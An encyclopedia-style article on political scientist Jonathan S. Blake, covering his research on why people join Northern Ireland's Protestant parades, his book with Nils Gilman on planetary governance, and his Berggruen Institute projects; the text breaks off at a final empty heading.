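# Jonathan S. Blake: from the study of nationalism to the Berggruen Institute's Planetary Program

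## Doctoral research and the book on Northern Ireland's parades, to 2019

Jonathan S. Blake is an American political scientist and associate director of programs at the Berggruen Institute, a research institution in Los Angeles. He leads research projects in its Planetary Program, which studies how to govern problems that span the Earth. He has written two books. The first, *Contentious Rituals* (2019), is about why people in Northern Ireland join Protestant parades that many of their Catholic neighbours resent. The second, *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), written with Nils Gilman, is about how to govern problems too large for any single country, such as climate change and pandemics.

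Blake received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2015 for *Ritual Contention in Divided Societies*, a dissertation on Northern Ireland's Protestant parades. He writes in the abstract that there are more than 2,500 of these parades a year, that many Catholics see them as triumphalist and hateful, and that they undermine both the political peace process and grassroots peace-building. The dissertation examines why people take part despite this harm. Blake published a journal article on the views of local leaders in 2017, and Oxford University Press published the book in April 2019.

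### Two communities and their parades

Northern Ireland has two main communities. Unionists, most of them Protestant, want it to remain in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, most of them Catholic, want it to join a united Ireland. "Loyalist", the word Blake uses for the parades, usually refers to the more assertive and often working-class part of unionism. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner defined nationalism as the principle that the boundaries of the nation and the state should match. By that definition both communities are nationalist, though only one uses the name, because each wants the border to follow its own nation, British or Irish.

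From the late 1960s, paramilitary groups on both sides and the British state fought in the Troubles, a conflict that killed several thousand people. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 officially ended the conflict and set up a government in which the two communities share power. Most schools and many urban neighbourhoods remain segregated.

Protestants in Ireland have paraded since the 1770s. The main organizer today is the Orange Order, a Protestant fraternity modelled on the Freemasons that dates from the end of the eighteenth century. The season peaks on 12 July, "the Twelfth", which commemorates the Protestant King William of Orange's victory over the Catholic James II at the Battle of the Boyne in 1690. In Belfast, bands with flutes and very large drums set out from different parts of the city and converge on the centre. The marchers then walk to a field on the outskirts for speeches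 and a religious service. Many have been drinking by the time they walk back. Nearly two-thirds of Protestants attend a march that day. Smaller parades to church services, with formal black dress and few onlookers, take place through much of the year.

Only a minority of parades cause a dispute. The Parades Commission, an independent public body, can change a route, limit numbers or forbid certain music, and it labels a parade "sensitive" when it might raise tension. Most sensitive parades pass through or beside an area where the other community is the majority. The political scientist Kit Rickard said in *The Impact of Parades in Northern Ireland*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, that there are between 100 and 300 sensitive parades a year. That is roughly 4 to 12 percent of the about 2,600 parades of all kinds held in an average year. The label also covers every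 Pride march in Northern Ireland, because religious organizations object to them.

The few disputed marches can be very bitter. At Drumcree, outside Portadown, the Orange Order's efforts to march through a Catholic area led to standoffs with the police and to riots. From 2001 the most contentious dispute moved to the Crumlin Road in Belfast, where there was rioting in some years but not in others. Brodie sets out to explain why in *Peaceful Protest or Petrol Bombs?*. According to a London School of Economics blog, 72 percent of Catholics would bar the Orange Order from marching through nationalist areas, compared with 7.5 percent of Protestants.

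### Why people march

People who march know all this, which makes their participation a puzzle. Parading also takes a lot of time, since the bands practise for hours before they appear in public. And if a parade does uphold the Protestant position in Northern Ireland, it does so for every Protestant, including those who stayed at home. Scholars of collective action have long asked why anyone works for a benefit that others will get without helping.

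One prominent family of theories about ethnic conflict holds that political elites stir up hostility because it helps them keep power. Blake (2017), in *Ethnic elites and rituals of provocation*, tested part of this by surveying Protestant elected officials and clergy and interviewing former paramilitaries. The politicians tended to support provocative parades, but the clergy and former paramilitaries did not. The theory therefore fits the politicians but not the other two groups, who also have standing in Protestant districts. It also does little to explain why a flute player gives up evenings for a parade, even if it explains why a politician would want a large one. According to a review by Gladys Ganiel of Queen's University Belfast for the website Slugger O'Toole, Blake complains that the academic literature dwells on what elites gain from such events and overlooks the people who take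 part.

For the book, Blake conducted more than 80 interviews with members of the loyal orders and bands, people who had given up parading, politicians, community leaders, former prisoners and Protestant clergy. He also watched parades, sat in on band practices and ran a household survey of randomly selected respondents in a Protestant area of Belfast. The survey included both people who parade and people who do not, which allowed him to compare them. Interviews with marchers alone could turup traits, such as strong faith or dislike of Catholics, that are equally common among their neighbours who do not march and therefore cannot explain why some people do.

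In his second chapter, "For God and Ulster, Self-Interest, or Social Networks?", Blake examines the three explanations named in the title and concludes that the prevailing theories do not fully explain who takes part. Hostility, the explanation most critics of the parades would give, has little support. Nicholas Baker, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, reviewed the book for an LSE blog in February 2020 and reported from the survey that most participants do not associate anti-Catholic feeling with parading. This finding calls for some caution, since few people will tell a visiting academic that they march out of hatred. Blake does not rule out hostile motives, but argues that most people take part for other reasons.

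Blake thinks the theories overlook the fact that a parade is a ritual. He defines contentious rituals as "repeated, symbolic actions that make contested claims" and that others in society actively challenge. This excludes strikes and protest marches, which make a demand that somebody could grant and end when it is granted or the participants give up, whereas the Twelfth makes no such demand and is repeated every July. It also excludes a village procession to which nobody objects, since that ritual is not contentious. Many other events would still fit the definition, including the Israeli nationalist flag march through Muslim parts of Jerusalem's Old City and some Hindu processions in India. Blake cites the political scientist Donald Horowitz's finding that such events are among the most frequent triggers of ethnic riots anywhere.

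If a parade is a ritual, people may well take part for its own sake, rather than for a result, as they would in a strike. The reasons Blake's interviewees gave were mostly of this sort. They spoke of expressing who they are together with others, and of keeping up a tradition handed down by their parents and grandparents. One told him that being Protestant was "just the pride and the understanding of being a member of it". Some boasted about how well known their band was. They enjoyed the music and the company, both on the day and during the long preparation, and Blake called the chapter on motives "Parading Mainly For Fun and Process". Participants also wanted to communicate something to outsiders, partly by inviting them to come and watch.

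This partly solves the problem of the free benefit. Someone who stays at home may share in whatever the parade does for Protestants as a group, but only marchers get the pleasure of marching. Blake also links the parades' hold on people to a sense of loss after 1998, when Protestants could no longer dominate the government of Northern Ireland, and to an older siege mentality that the loss strengthened.

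### Culture against politics

Blake's interviewees insisted that parading is culture and has nothing to do with politics. He found that most of them treat culture and politics as mutually exclusive and define each by its contrast with the other. He calls this anti-politics, which means taking "an active and antagonistic stance" against politics, whereas an apolitical person is merely not involved. On this view, a parade is above political dispute.

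The paradox is that these parades celebrate one side's military victory, sometimes on streets where the other side lives, and that violence has followed some of them for decades. Blake uses the idea of anti-politics to explain how participants live with that. If a parade is culture, anyone who takes offence has misunderstood it or is making trouble on purpose, and the marcher has no reason to feel responsible for the result. Ganiel thinks this is why people who parade and people who do not are "almost always talking past each other". It also explains why many marchers sincerely believe that their culture is under attack, since they see a ban on a route as a political attack on something that was never political.

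Blake reports this belief with sympathy, but he does not share it. "There is political power in anti-politics", he writes. Calling a practice culture exempts it from the criticism, debate and compromise that democratic life ordinarily requires, and so gives what he calls a "free pass" to conduct that people would not normally accept. He adds that only groups with a fairly privileged relationship to the state can keep up a contentious ritual for long, because they need police protection while they perform it. When an event claims to represent a whole culture but much of the local population wants no part of it, it also silences those people.

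The dispute over routes is an example. Giovanni Hollenweger, who interviewed people on both sides in Belfast in 2023, said on UCL Uncovering Politics that many Catholics objected only to parades passing through or near Catholic areas. That objection seems negotiable, but when he asked Protestants why they used those streets, they usually answered that it was tradition, that the areas had once been Protestant, and that they would not change because the population had. An appeal to tradition leaves very little to negotiate. It does not always protect a parade's route, however. The Parades Commission does reroute marches, including Drumcree, and according to the LSE blog 90 percent of Orangemen reject the Commission's existence. Anti-politics would lead one to expect this, because weighing marchers' rights against residents' rights already treats the parade as a political matter.

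It is less certain how far this stance extends beyond Blake's interviewees. Evans and Tonge (2017), in *Religious, Political, and Geographical Determinants of Attitudes to Protestant Parades*, write that many Protestants see the marches as legitimate cultural, religious and also political expressions, of loyalty to the Crown and support for the United Kingdom. They are describing Protestants in general, and marchers may well talk differently from those who approve from a distance. Still, their description suggests that not all Protestants sharply separate culture from politics.

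### Reception

Reviewing the book in *Mobilization*, Robert White thought its greatest strength was the data Blake had collected to test theories of collective behaviour. Jonathan Evershed, in *Irish Political Studies*, called it "fresh and innovative" and useful even to seasoned scholars of Northern Ireland. Both remarks come from the publisher's selection, which would naturally leave out complaints. Ganiel praised Blake for letting marchers speak for themselves and found his portrait of them "refreshingly human", while noting that he is critical of parading and of how the authorities have managed it.

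Baker admired the book too, but objected that Blake did nearly all of the research in and around Belfast. He thought "Parading the Nation in Belfast" might have been a more accurate subtitle, and he wanted to see the same study in Derry, a city whose name is in dispute. He also found the historical sources dated, because Blake relies mostly on histories more than twenty years old, including A.T.Q. Stewart's *The Narrow Ground* (1977) and Richard Rose's *Governing without Consensus* (1971).

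The first objection is more serious. The household survey covers one Protestant area of Belfast, where segregated districts are unusually close together. A band in a market town with few Catholics nearby may face no dispute over its parades, so its members may have no need of anti-politics. The age of the histories matters less, because the central claims rest on Blake's interviews with marchers and the survey, not on his reading about the seventeenth century.

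### A later test of what parades do

Blake studied why people march, but did not measure how marching affects anyone's opinions. His dissertation mentions the harm parades do at the outset, but as a premise. In *Contentious Rituals and Intergroup Relations*, published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in October 2025, Rickard, Hollenweger and colleagues used his concept and tested that premise. They expected parades to worsen Protestants' attitudes by raising pride in a victory over the other side, and Catholics' attitudes by provoking them.

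The researchers collected the Parades Commission's public records of more than 55,000 parades between 2002 and 2022 and mapped their starting points. They matched these to election surveys from five years between 2003 and 2019, with almost 7,000 respondents. Respondents said whether they would mind a close relative marrying someone of another religion, and whether they would prefer a mixed school for their children. People in constituencies with more sensitive parades were less favourable to both. The association held after the researchers allowed for age, gender, education, religion and the total number of parades, and for schooling it seemed to grow stronger over time.

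This cannot establish the direction of causation. Organizers may route parades through places where relations are already bad, or residents there may be quicker to object, which is how a parade comes to count as sensitive. To get closer to cause and effect, Rickard and colleagues used a survey of 1,024 people in 32 poor and segregated urban neighbourhoods, conducted from May to September 2022. Interviewers reached 229 of them before the Twelfth and the rest afterwards. If the interview dates were more or less random, the two groups should differ only in whether the height of the season had passed. Of those interviewed before the Twelfth, 63 percent said they would prefer to live in a mixed-religion neighbourhood, compared with 58 percent of those interviewed afterwards.

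The five-point gap is small, and with only 229 people in the earlier group, its margin of error is around seven points either way. The case for a real effect depends on narrower comparisons between people surveyed in the month before the Twelfth and people surveyed in the weeks after it, controlling for age, gender, education and income. These showed a drop among both Protestants and Catholics. The drop was no longer statistically significant after a month among Protestants, but appeared to last beyond the end of the survey among Catholics. In their conclusion, the researchers nevertheless attribute the negative effect mainly to Protestants, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The earlier group also contained fewer Protestants and had slightly lower incomes, and the researchers could not rule out some other change in mood over the summer. They call the estimate "quasi-causal", and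 Rickard said on UCL Uncovering Politics that he used even that sort of language loosely.

This is compatible with Blake's findings. A man can march because he loves the music and his father marched, and still leave the Catholics on the next street less willing to live among Protestants. If anything, the two findings together make the problem harder, because efforts to reduce sectarian hatred among marchers would target a motive that most of them say they do not have.

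The last part of the study, ten days of fieldwork in Belfast in July 2023 with eight formal interviews, bears more directly on the book. Protestants talked about pride, family and community, much as they had to Blake, while Catholics talked about provocation and domination. Rickard and colleagues had not expected Protestants to talk about provocation too. The Protestants saw the protests against parades as a republican strategy to goad them into violence and make them look bad, and one admitted that "our people are only too willing to react". Each side thus regards its own conduct as a response to the other's. The marchers also see the protests as political, though they say their own parades carry no political message.

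## Think-tank posts and the book with Nils Gilman, 2015 to 2025

After his doctorate, Blake worked at research organizations, and his published biographies mention no university teaching post. A podcast's guest page, *Jonathan Blake*, lists research roles at the Columbia Global Policy Initiative, the Chumir Foundation (a Canadian charity concerned with ethics in public life) and the RAND Corporation, but gives no dates. The international relations scholar Michael Doyle became director of the Columbia initiative in 2013. In 2015, according to the New Lines Institute's *Michael Doyle*, he convened a commission that drafted the Model International Mobility Convention, a proposed treaty on people who cross borders. Blake says he began thinking about migration while working at think tanks, and this may have been at the Columbia initiative.

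By February 2018 he was an associate political scientist at RAND, a large nonprofit research organization. An author note on AbeBooks' *Jonathan S. Blake* places him at RAND's Santa Monica office. Reading Length's catalogue page *Jonathan S. Blake* lists four RAND reports under his name, dated 2019 to 2022. They cover the presentation of news in different media, African-led peace operations, a possible peace agreement for Afghanistan, and "undergoverned spaces". None of the titles mentions climate or migration.

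In *We Are Almost Dead* (2018), an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* on five books about refugees and citizenship, Blake argued that the refugee crisis is a political problem, because governments decide who may cross a border. Most people cannot move between countries as easily as goods and capital, so where they are born largely determines how they live. The rich can avoid this by buying citizenship, which at least eight countries sell. One of the books describes how the United Arab Emirates bought citizenship of the Comoros, a poor island state off Africa, for its stateless residents at $6,000 to $8,000 each. Under the deal, they could not vote in the Comoros or live there permanently.

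Blake blamed European governments for choosing badly. Italy's naval rescue operation saved more than 100,000 people in a year, but Italy ended it in October 2014 and the European Union replaced it with a smaller border patrol, on the theory that rescues encouraged people to set out. In the following months even more people tried to cross, and many more died. Blake's argument implied that states could do better if they wanted to, but he later came to think that some problems are beyond even a well-meaning national government.

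### Two meanings of "global"

Blake explained his change of subject in *Defining the Planetary with Jonathan Blake*, a podcast interview produced by Swissnex, a Swiss science consulate in the United States. To him, climate change and migration seemed to fall outside the order of nation-states, and words such as "international" and "global" did not quite describe them. He found a better word, "planetary", in the work of the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty.

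Chakrabarty argues that people confuse two meanings of "global." In "globalization" it refers to things that humans move around the world for their own purposes, such as goods and money. In "global climate change" it refers to processes that nobody directs, such as the movement of carbon through the atmosphere. Blake calls it a category error to think about the climate in the terms people use for trade. A government can tax an import or stop it at the port, but it cannot do either to carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

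Migration, one of the two subjects that led Blake to the planetary, does not fit this distinction well. He lists people among the things that globalization moves, so migration belongs largely to the older category. The book he went on to write is mainly about climate change and pandemics.

Blake found Chakrabarty's critique compelling, but as a political scientist he felt it lacked an account of what to do in response. He and Nils Gilman set out to provide one.

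### Writing the book

Blake joined the Berggruen Institute in early 2021 and began writing with Gilman at about the same time. Gilman is a historian whose first book, *Mandarins of the Future* (2004), is about modernization theory, the Cold War idea that poor countries would develop as rich ones had. He later co-edited a book on the black-market side of globalization. At the Institute he oversaw research and fellowships, and he is deputy editor of its magazine, *Noema*.

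*Noema* published their essay "Governing in the Planetary Age" on 9 March 2021. According to the summary on Blake's *Noema* author page, planetary problems have left nation-states without enough legitimacy or effectiveness, so states must delegate some of their responsibilities upward to planetary institutions. The essay contained the core of the book, which came out three years later.

Gilman told the Rockefeller Foundation that by early 2022 he and Blake were stuck. The foundation gave them a residency that March at its Bellagio Center in Italy. They arrived with every chapter drafted except the introduction and conclusion. During the residency they edited the chapters, worked out how the book fitted together and sketched the missing parts. They also tried the argument on the other residents, some of whom worked in public health and could describe how the pandemic had gone in their countries.

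Stanford University Press published *Children of a Modest Star* in 2024. Its title comes from a poem W. H. Auden wrote in 1940. Blake and Gilman hoped that political leaders would read the book. *H-Diplo Roundtable XXVI-24* (2025), by Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, contains long reviews by three scholars and a reply from Blake and Gilman.

### The argument

Blake and Gilman start from the observation that viruses and carbon dioxide cross borders freely, but most of the authority and money for dealing with them belongs to national governments, which have no power abroad. They think international bodies do not solve this problem because those bodies answer to their member states. Blake's example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement. He told Swissnex that the delegates represented their countries, and mainly important interests within those countries, and that nobody was there to say what would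 be good for the planet as a whole. He attributes this failure to anthropocentrism, the habit of putting humans at the centre of everything, and to national sovereignty, each state's claim to final authority within its own borders.

Much of the book's first half shows that this arrangement is recent. Gilman told Long Now (2024), an organization that promotes long-term thinking, that almost half the world's people did not live in nation-states at the end of the Second World War. Many of them lived in empires. Blake added that Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Jawaharlal Nehru of India, now remembered as founders of nation-states, had wanted other arrangements and took the nation-state as a second choice. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 54 percent of Americans favoured making the United Nations a world government with a military. This history shows that sovereignty can change, but it is awkward evidence for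 Blake and Gilman because the alternatives had powerful supporters and still lost.

They think the case is stronger now because people know more. Humans had been altering the atmosphere since the nineteenth century, but mainstream scientists did not understand this until the second half of the twentieth, and nobody could try to govern the process without knowing about it. The authors use "planetary sapience", a term from the theorist Benjamin Bratton, for the knowledge of the Earth that satellites, sensors and computers have since made possible.

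Blake rejects world government, though it might seem the obvious answer. He says hardly anyone apart from climate scientists cares about the planet's average temperature. People care about its effects where they live, which depend on the local terrain, ecology and economy, and a single decree from the top cannot take these into account.

He and Gilman instead propose planetary subsidiarity, the rule that the smallest institution able to deal with a problem should govern it. A larger one would act only when smaller ones can't, for instance because the problem crosses several jurisdictions. Under this rule, a few of the powers that nation-states now hold would move up to planetary institutions, and many would move down to regions, cities or even neighbourhood councils. National governments would keep important work, above all managing their economies and deciding how to distribute the proceeds.

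The history of disease control suggests why several levels have to work together. To eradicate smallpox, the World Health Organization needed governors, mayors, religious figures and village leaders to persuade people to accept the vaccine. Malaria was harder because mosquitoes carry it, and a campaign to wipe them out with pesticides failed. The authors take the contrast as evidence that institutions have to govern people as part of an ecosystem.

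### Climate change, from the city upward

Under planetary subsidiarity, different institutions would handle different parts of climate change. Adapting to its effects is mostly local. Los Angeles has to prepare for heat waves, fires and drought, while Miami faces rising seas and hurricanes. City officials know their own streets and hazards, and some decisions could go to a neighbourhood council.

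Cities would also join networks of places with similar problems. Gilman suggests that Los Angeles has more to learn from Perth or Cape Town than from Miami, which has more in common with Manila or Dhaka. Today a mayor facing a disaster first phones Washington. Blake imagines the mayor first phoning the network's secretariat, whose staff would know which other cities had been through the same thing. C40, a group of about 100 cities that share climate expertise and sometimes resources, is an early version of such a network. National governments would still run the wider economy and presumably decide who pays for sea walls.

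Cutting emissions is different, because exhaust from a car in Los Angeles warms the whole planet. No city or country can control total emissions alone, so under the rule, this part of the problem goes to a proposed global body called the planetary atmospheric steward. Two existing bodies do part of the steward's job. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science but cannot order anyone to act on it, and the UN climate convention tries to coordinate national policies. Blake describes the steward as "an IPCC with teeth". It would have the panel's knowledge and the authority to rule out a course of action that its models showed to be dangerous. Blake and Gilman also propose a similar Planetary Pandemic Agency, with enforcement powers that the World Health Organization lacks.

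The city networks are the most convincing part of the scheme, because some already exist and no state had to give up anything to create them. They do less about unequal wealth between cities, because good advice does not make flood defences affordable. Simon Dalby, who studies environmental security and reviewed the book for Sluga and colleagues, points out that Rotterdam has engineering options against flooding that Jakarta cannot afford.

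### Enforcement without an army

The steward would have no army and would depend on governments that do. A friend kept asking Blake and Gilman, "Where are the guns?", and they list the question among the unanswered ones at the end of the book. When Brendan Karch raised it in an interview for Swissnex, Blake said that he had no easy answer but offered the International Atomic Energy Agency as a partial model. Its inspectors enter some of the most closely guarded sites in the world, tag nuclear material and keep cameras running around the clock. Countries accept this even though the agency has no soldiers.

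The comparison works well for inspection. Satellites and sensors could help a steward check a country's emissions, much as tags and cameras help the agency account for uranium. But the agency checks whether states keep promises they have already made, at a limited number of sites. The steward would set the limits, which would affect almost every power station, farm and car. The agency also cannot punish a state that breaks its promises. It can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

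The agency is also an intergovernmental body, the kind that Blake and Gilman say answers to states instead of to the problem. Blake presents it as an achievement of the current international system. The same is true of another success he cites, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states phased out chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer. Both examples support the case for better treaties at least as well as the case for a new authority above the state. In one of the futures they sketch in the book, Blake and Gilman allow that modest reforms, such as closer cooperation between states, could be enough.

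In his other defence of the steward, Blake told Karch that such institutions might be decades or even centuries away, and that he and Gilman mean their ideas as provocations. That is a reasonable defence of a thought experiment, but on that timescale the steward would come too late for the emissions of the next few decades, which are a large part of the emergency he and Gilman describe.

### Rule by experts

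Voters may object to scientists setting limits for everyone else. Karch gave the example of Switzerland, where voters in February 2025 rejected, by roughly two to one, a youth party's initiative to write respect for planetary boundaries into the constitution. These boundaries are scientific limits on how much strain the Earth's systems can take. Karch noted that such amendments usually do badly there and that the campaign's message may have been weak, but he still saw the result as a fairly wholesale rejection.

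Blake agreed that planetary institutions would need popular consent, especially as they could not use force. But he argued that even an imperfectly democratic institution would be an improvement, because relations between states are a form of anarchy in which nobody elects anyone to look after the planet.

This is a fair point about the international level, where a farmer in Bangladesh has no vote on American emissions. It is less persuasive for the Swiss, who do vote on their own climate policy and would lose some of that control to the steward. They would gain a say over other countries' emissions only if the steward were itself democratic, and Blake and Gilman leave open who would appoint its members and how. In the book they call their proposal an "unapologetic call for empowering technocracy", which is hard to reconcile with Blake's emphasis on consent. Moving other powers down to cities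 would give voters more control over local matters, but would not restore their control over climate policy.

### The H-Diplo reviews

Stefanie Fishel, an international relations scholar in Australia, was the warmest of the three reviewers. She notes that she is a former colleague of Blake and Gilman through a Berggruen Institute project. She praised the book for including other species in a study of institutions, but wanted more on Indigenous and non-Western traditions, many of which never separated humans from the rest of nature. Blake and Gilman agreed and pointed to New Zealand, where the Whanganui River has representatives on the board that manages its watershed. They conceded that this falls short of what Māori communities originally asked for.

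Dalby welcomed the book too, but doubted that small is always better. Local governments can be reactionary or tyrannical, and a developer may want to build on the one wetland that migrating birds depend on. Blake and Gilman replied that subsidiarity already deals with this, because a local body that fails to achieve "habitability and multispecies flourishing" would lose its authority over the matter to a larger one. But somebody has to decide that the local body has failed. If the larger body decides, it would gain authority by finding a failure, and could use a rule meant to protect local government to override it.

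Dalby also thought that the book had fallen back on the territorial state, even though some matters, such as airline safety, have no natural territory, and similar ecosystems on different continents may need the same treatment. Blake and Gilman accepted the observation but defended their choice. They answered that people live in particular places, and they doubted that institutions without a territory could exercise much authority.

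The historian Glenda Sluga, who introduced the roundtable, noted that Blake and Gilman show less interest in capitalism than in the nation-state, and they did not address this in their reply. Yet Blake gives economics a large role in his account of the past. He told Swissnex that famous photographs of the Earth from space and the first Earth Day opened the way to planetary politics in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but that neoliberalism, with its vision of an unregulated world market, won instead. If he is right, reassigning powers among governments may not be enough.

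Sabine Selchow of the European University Institute made the most fundamental criticism. She found the book engaging, but argued that Blake and Gilman treat climate change as a larger version of an ordinary problem, manageable with better science and adjusted institutions. Drawing on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, she sees climate change as a product of modern institutions working as intended, since industry and national governments pursued growth and achieved it. Institutions built on the same assumptions might then manage the symptoms while preserving the way of life that causes them. She wanted a new language for describing the world before anyone designs new agencies for it.

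Blake and Gilman answered sharply that "Practicality rather than purity is our ambition." They wrote that critical theory has reduced neither greenhouse gas emissions nor the loss of species, and that they want to put its ideas to use. Their own steward has reduced neither, so the same criticism applies to it. They also did not answer Selchow's main worry, that their institutions could make matters worse even if they worked as planned. But her alternative is vaguer than theirs, because she mentions research on how societies might collectively limit themselves without explaining how a government or a city would begin.

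## Leading the Planetary Program, 2021 to 2026

Blake directs the Planetary Program as part of his job as associate director of programs. The Berggruen Institute's *Planetary Compendium*, a web page about one of its projects, lists him as the program's director, but the notes to Blake and Schulz-Forberg's *Rethinking Global Governance with the Planetary Compendium*, a podcast interview published in May 2026, list him as its associate director. This probably doesn't reflect a change of duties, since he was already directing the program in June 2023, according to a biography in the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *From the Global to the Planetary* (2023). He is also an associate editor of *Noema*, according to his author page there, *Jonathan Blake*.

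The Institute, a private nonprofit, also has offices in Beijing and Venice. Blake describes it as quite small, so he often works with people at universities and other research organizations. The Planetary Summit it hosted in Venice in 2024 drew a large and eager audience, according to Sluga's introduction to the H-Diplo roundtable. In *Seeding Collaboration Toward Planetary Action*, Scott interviewed Blake and Jade Clemons, the program's senior manager. Clemons hoped that the word "planetary" would one day be as common as "global" and "international".

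### A map without borders

Blake's team made the Planetary Portal website with the Panel on Planetary Thinking at the University of Giessen in Germany, and it went online before his book with Gilman came out. Each dot on its world map represents an organization that works on planetary questions, such as a university research centre or an NGO. Visitors can filter the dots by subject and open a short description of each organization. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Planetary Portal*, the two teams compiled the list themselves, and organizations can use a form to ask to be added or removed.

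The map has no national borders, because its makers wanted to show a planet rather than a set of countries. It uses an unfamiliar projection, the Peirce quincuncial, which fits the world into a square with the North Pole in the middle and Antarctica divided among the corners. Blake said they chose it partly to disorient people and partly because they liked how it looked.

The website exists to help people find each other, but its map gives no contact details because getting consent from every organization would have taken too long. The team invited every organization on the map to an online launch, but time differences made it hard to bring people together. Blake admitted that the Portal is in some sense "just a map with dots on it", but he hoped that organizations would see that they belonged together and start to collaborate.

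### Planetary metaphysics

In a more abstract project, Blake and Boris Shoshitaishvili ask what human beings are from a planetary point of view. Earth scientists have found that humans now change the planet as a geological force does, but that finding does not determine how people should think of themselves. The Berggruen Institute's *Planetary Metaphysics* lists three ideas from the past century of Earth science. In the first, humans form a "noosphere", a layer of thought and feeling comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere. In the second, they are part of Gaia, a living Earth that keeps itself in balance. In the third, the Anthropocene, humanity is a force acting on the planet.

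The choice could matter for politics. Someone who sees humanity as a destructive force will probably want to restrain it, while someone who sees it as a planetary mind may want it to take charge.

Blake has also taken from Shoshitaishvili the more directly political argument that humans affect the whole planet but have no institution that gives them a say at that level. On this view, everyone is disenfranchised at the planetary level, including the technology billionaires who try to intervene in the Earth's systems. When Hagen Schulz-Forberg, who hosted the May 2026 interview, asked about poorer regions, Blake answered that planetary institutions could do most for the people who have least say now, such as a smallholder in India. He added that this was not guaranteed and that he might be naive. His caution is sensible, because rich countries and companies are usually better than smallholders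 at getting what they want from a new institution.

### Why the Compendium is not a book

In 2025 the Institute and Dark Matter Labs, a design and research organization, launched the Planetary Compendium, a website of case studies. Blake told Schulz-Forberg that most people would never read his 300-page book, and that discussion of the planetary had mostly stayed inside universities. So he and his colleagues decided against another edited volume. They asked specialists, many of them friends, for short pieces about real attempts to govern planetary matters, without jargon or new theory. A few of the pieces are set in the future.

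The site took about a year to make. It has animation and sound, including humpback songs on the page about whales. Although the project is aimed at people who won't read a difficult book, Blake said that parts of the site are difficult on purpose, because he wanted people to spend time there and not flick through it as they would on TikTok.

Blake and Gilman wrote the case study on the atomic energy agency. Other case studies cover Himalayan glaciers and the restoration of Owens Lake, in the California valley that Los Angeles ruined for its water supply. Stefanie Fishel, who reviewed the book for H-Diplo, wrote one with Anthony Burke as a magazine interview set several decades in the future, after the world has saved the Amazon rainforest.

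### The Embassy of the North Sea

The Embassy of the North Sea began in The Hague in 2018. Its artists, scientists and legal thinkers explore how the sea and the things that live in it could take part in political decisions. Claudia Fernandez de Cordoba Farini of University College London wrote the Compendium's case study on it and describes the group's work in an article for the journal Lagoonscapes (2026). For a project on eels, the group mapped where eels can pass through Amsterdam's waters, where something blocks them and where the water is polluted. In January 2025 it brought together more than 230 people to rewrite parts of a UN declaration on the ocean from the perspectives of seagulls, jellyfish and lumps of metal ore on the seabed.

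On 6 October 2022 the group held a practice trial in the Peace Palace in The Hague, in which the Dutch state was asked, on behalf of the North Sea, to treat the sea as an independent entity. The evidence included two underwater recordings of coral, one silent and one full of life. The judge shared some reflections but gave no verdict, according to the magazine The Low Countries. Lawmakers would have to make any real change of status, as Spain's parliament did in 2022 when it gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a badly polluted lagoon. The lagoon was the first ecosystem in Europe to have that status at the national level.

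Fernandez de Cordoba Farini (2026), in *The North Sea as a Living Marine Democracy*, imagines how people might govern the sea in 2045. An Interspecies Assembly has seats for coastal towns, youth forums, migratory fish, kelp forests and seabed sediment. Eel stewards, seal guardians and others speak for the animals, using spawning data, migration patterns and sound recordings. When monitors detect bleaching coral off Jutland, the assembly's treasury sends emergency money within hours, leading to a temporary limit on fishing and support for people who lose income.

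She accepts that nobody can fully understand another species, and gives authority to those with the closest and longest relationship to it. For herring, that could well mean the crews who catch them. A steward with no stake in the catch would still have to choose between the seals and the cod they eat. The monitoring is much more practical because a government could limit fishing as soon as instruments showed damage, without first deciding whether fish have political rights.

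### Wallets for gorillas

Another of the Compendium's cases is about giving money to other species. In *Interspecies Money*, Ledgard (2021) argued that markets have failed to price nature correctly and that this threatens other species with mass extinction. He proposed a Bank for Other Species, a new kind of central bank that would distribute the equivalent of billions of dollars a year to non-human life in a digital currency. The animals would pay people living nearby for help. Ledgard thought the scheme would probably also reduce extreme poverty, because the poorest countries have the greatest variety of species.

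His company, Tehanu, has tried the idea on a family of mountain gorillas in Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park. According to Interspecies Internet's *Money as Memory* (2025), the gorillas received digital identities and wallets, and the project used AI and blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. The pilot began with 19 animals, according to *Gorillas with Digital Wallets* (2025) by Adastra, a company that worked on the technology. Money from a wallet might go to a farmer for removing a trap or mending a fence.

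Blake called this a way for the animals to pay for their own welfare, which overstates their part in it. Explorersweb, in *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts*, discussed Ledgard's example of a giraffe. The AI sets money aside for the giraffe and later decides how to spend it, and the giraffe has no part in either decision.

The better argument for the scheme is that it gives communities a strong financial reason to protect the animals around them, as Gilman and Mutesi Rusagara argue in Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*. Ordinary conservation payments can do that too, so the wallets would need some further advantage, such as getting more of the money to the people who do the work. Gilman and Rusagara also mention that Rwanda's gorilla population is growing by 3 percent a year, so further growth would not by itself show that the payments work.

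### The missing economics

Blake told Schulz-Forberg that he and Gilman had not said much about economics in their book and had not really dealt with it since. He called it one of the frontier questions and "really tricky". As a political scientist, he did not think he was the one to answer it, and he suggested it to graduate students looking for a dissertation topic. He said that people have found ways to put a price on carbon and nature, but that these are still far from the centre of the economy.

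This gap is more serious because of what he wants planetary institutions to do. He admires the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut" model, in which everyone has a decent minimum and the economy stays within what the planet can bear. That would require living standards to rise for many people in the Global South and some people in the Global North to face limits on their impact. Blake does not think nation-states can manage this. But in the book, he and Gilman left national governments to run their economies and distribute the proceeds. An institution that limited consumption in rich countries to make room for poor ones would take over much of that job, and Blake has not yet explained how it would work or who would pay.

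### Decades or centuries

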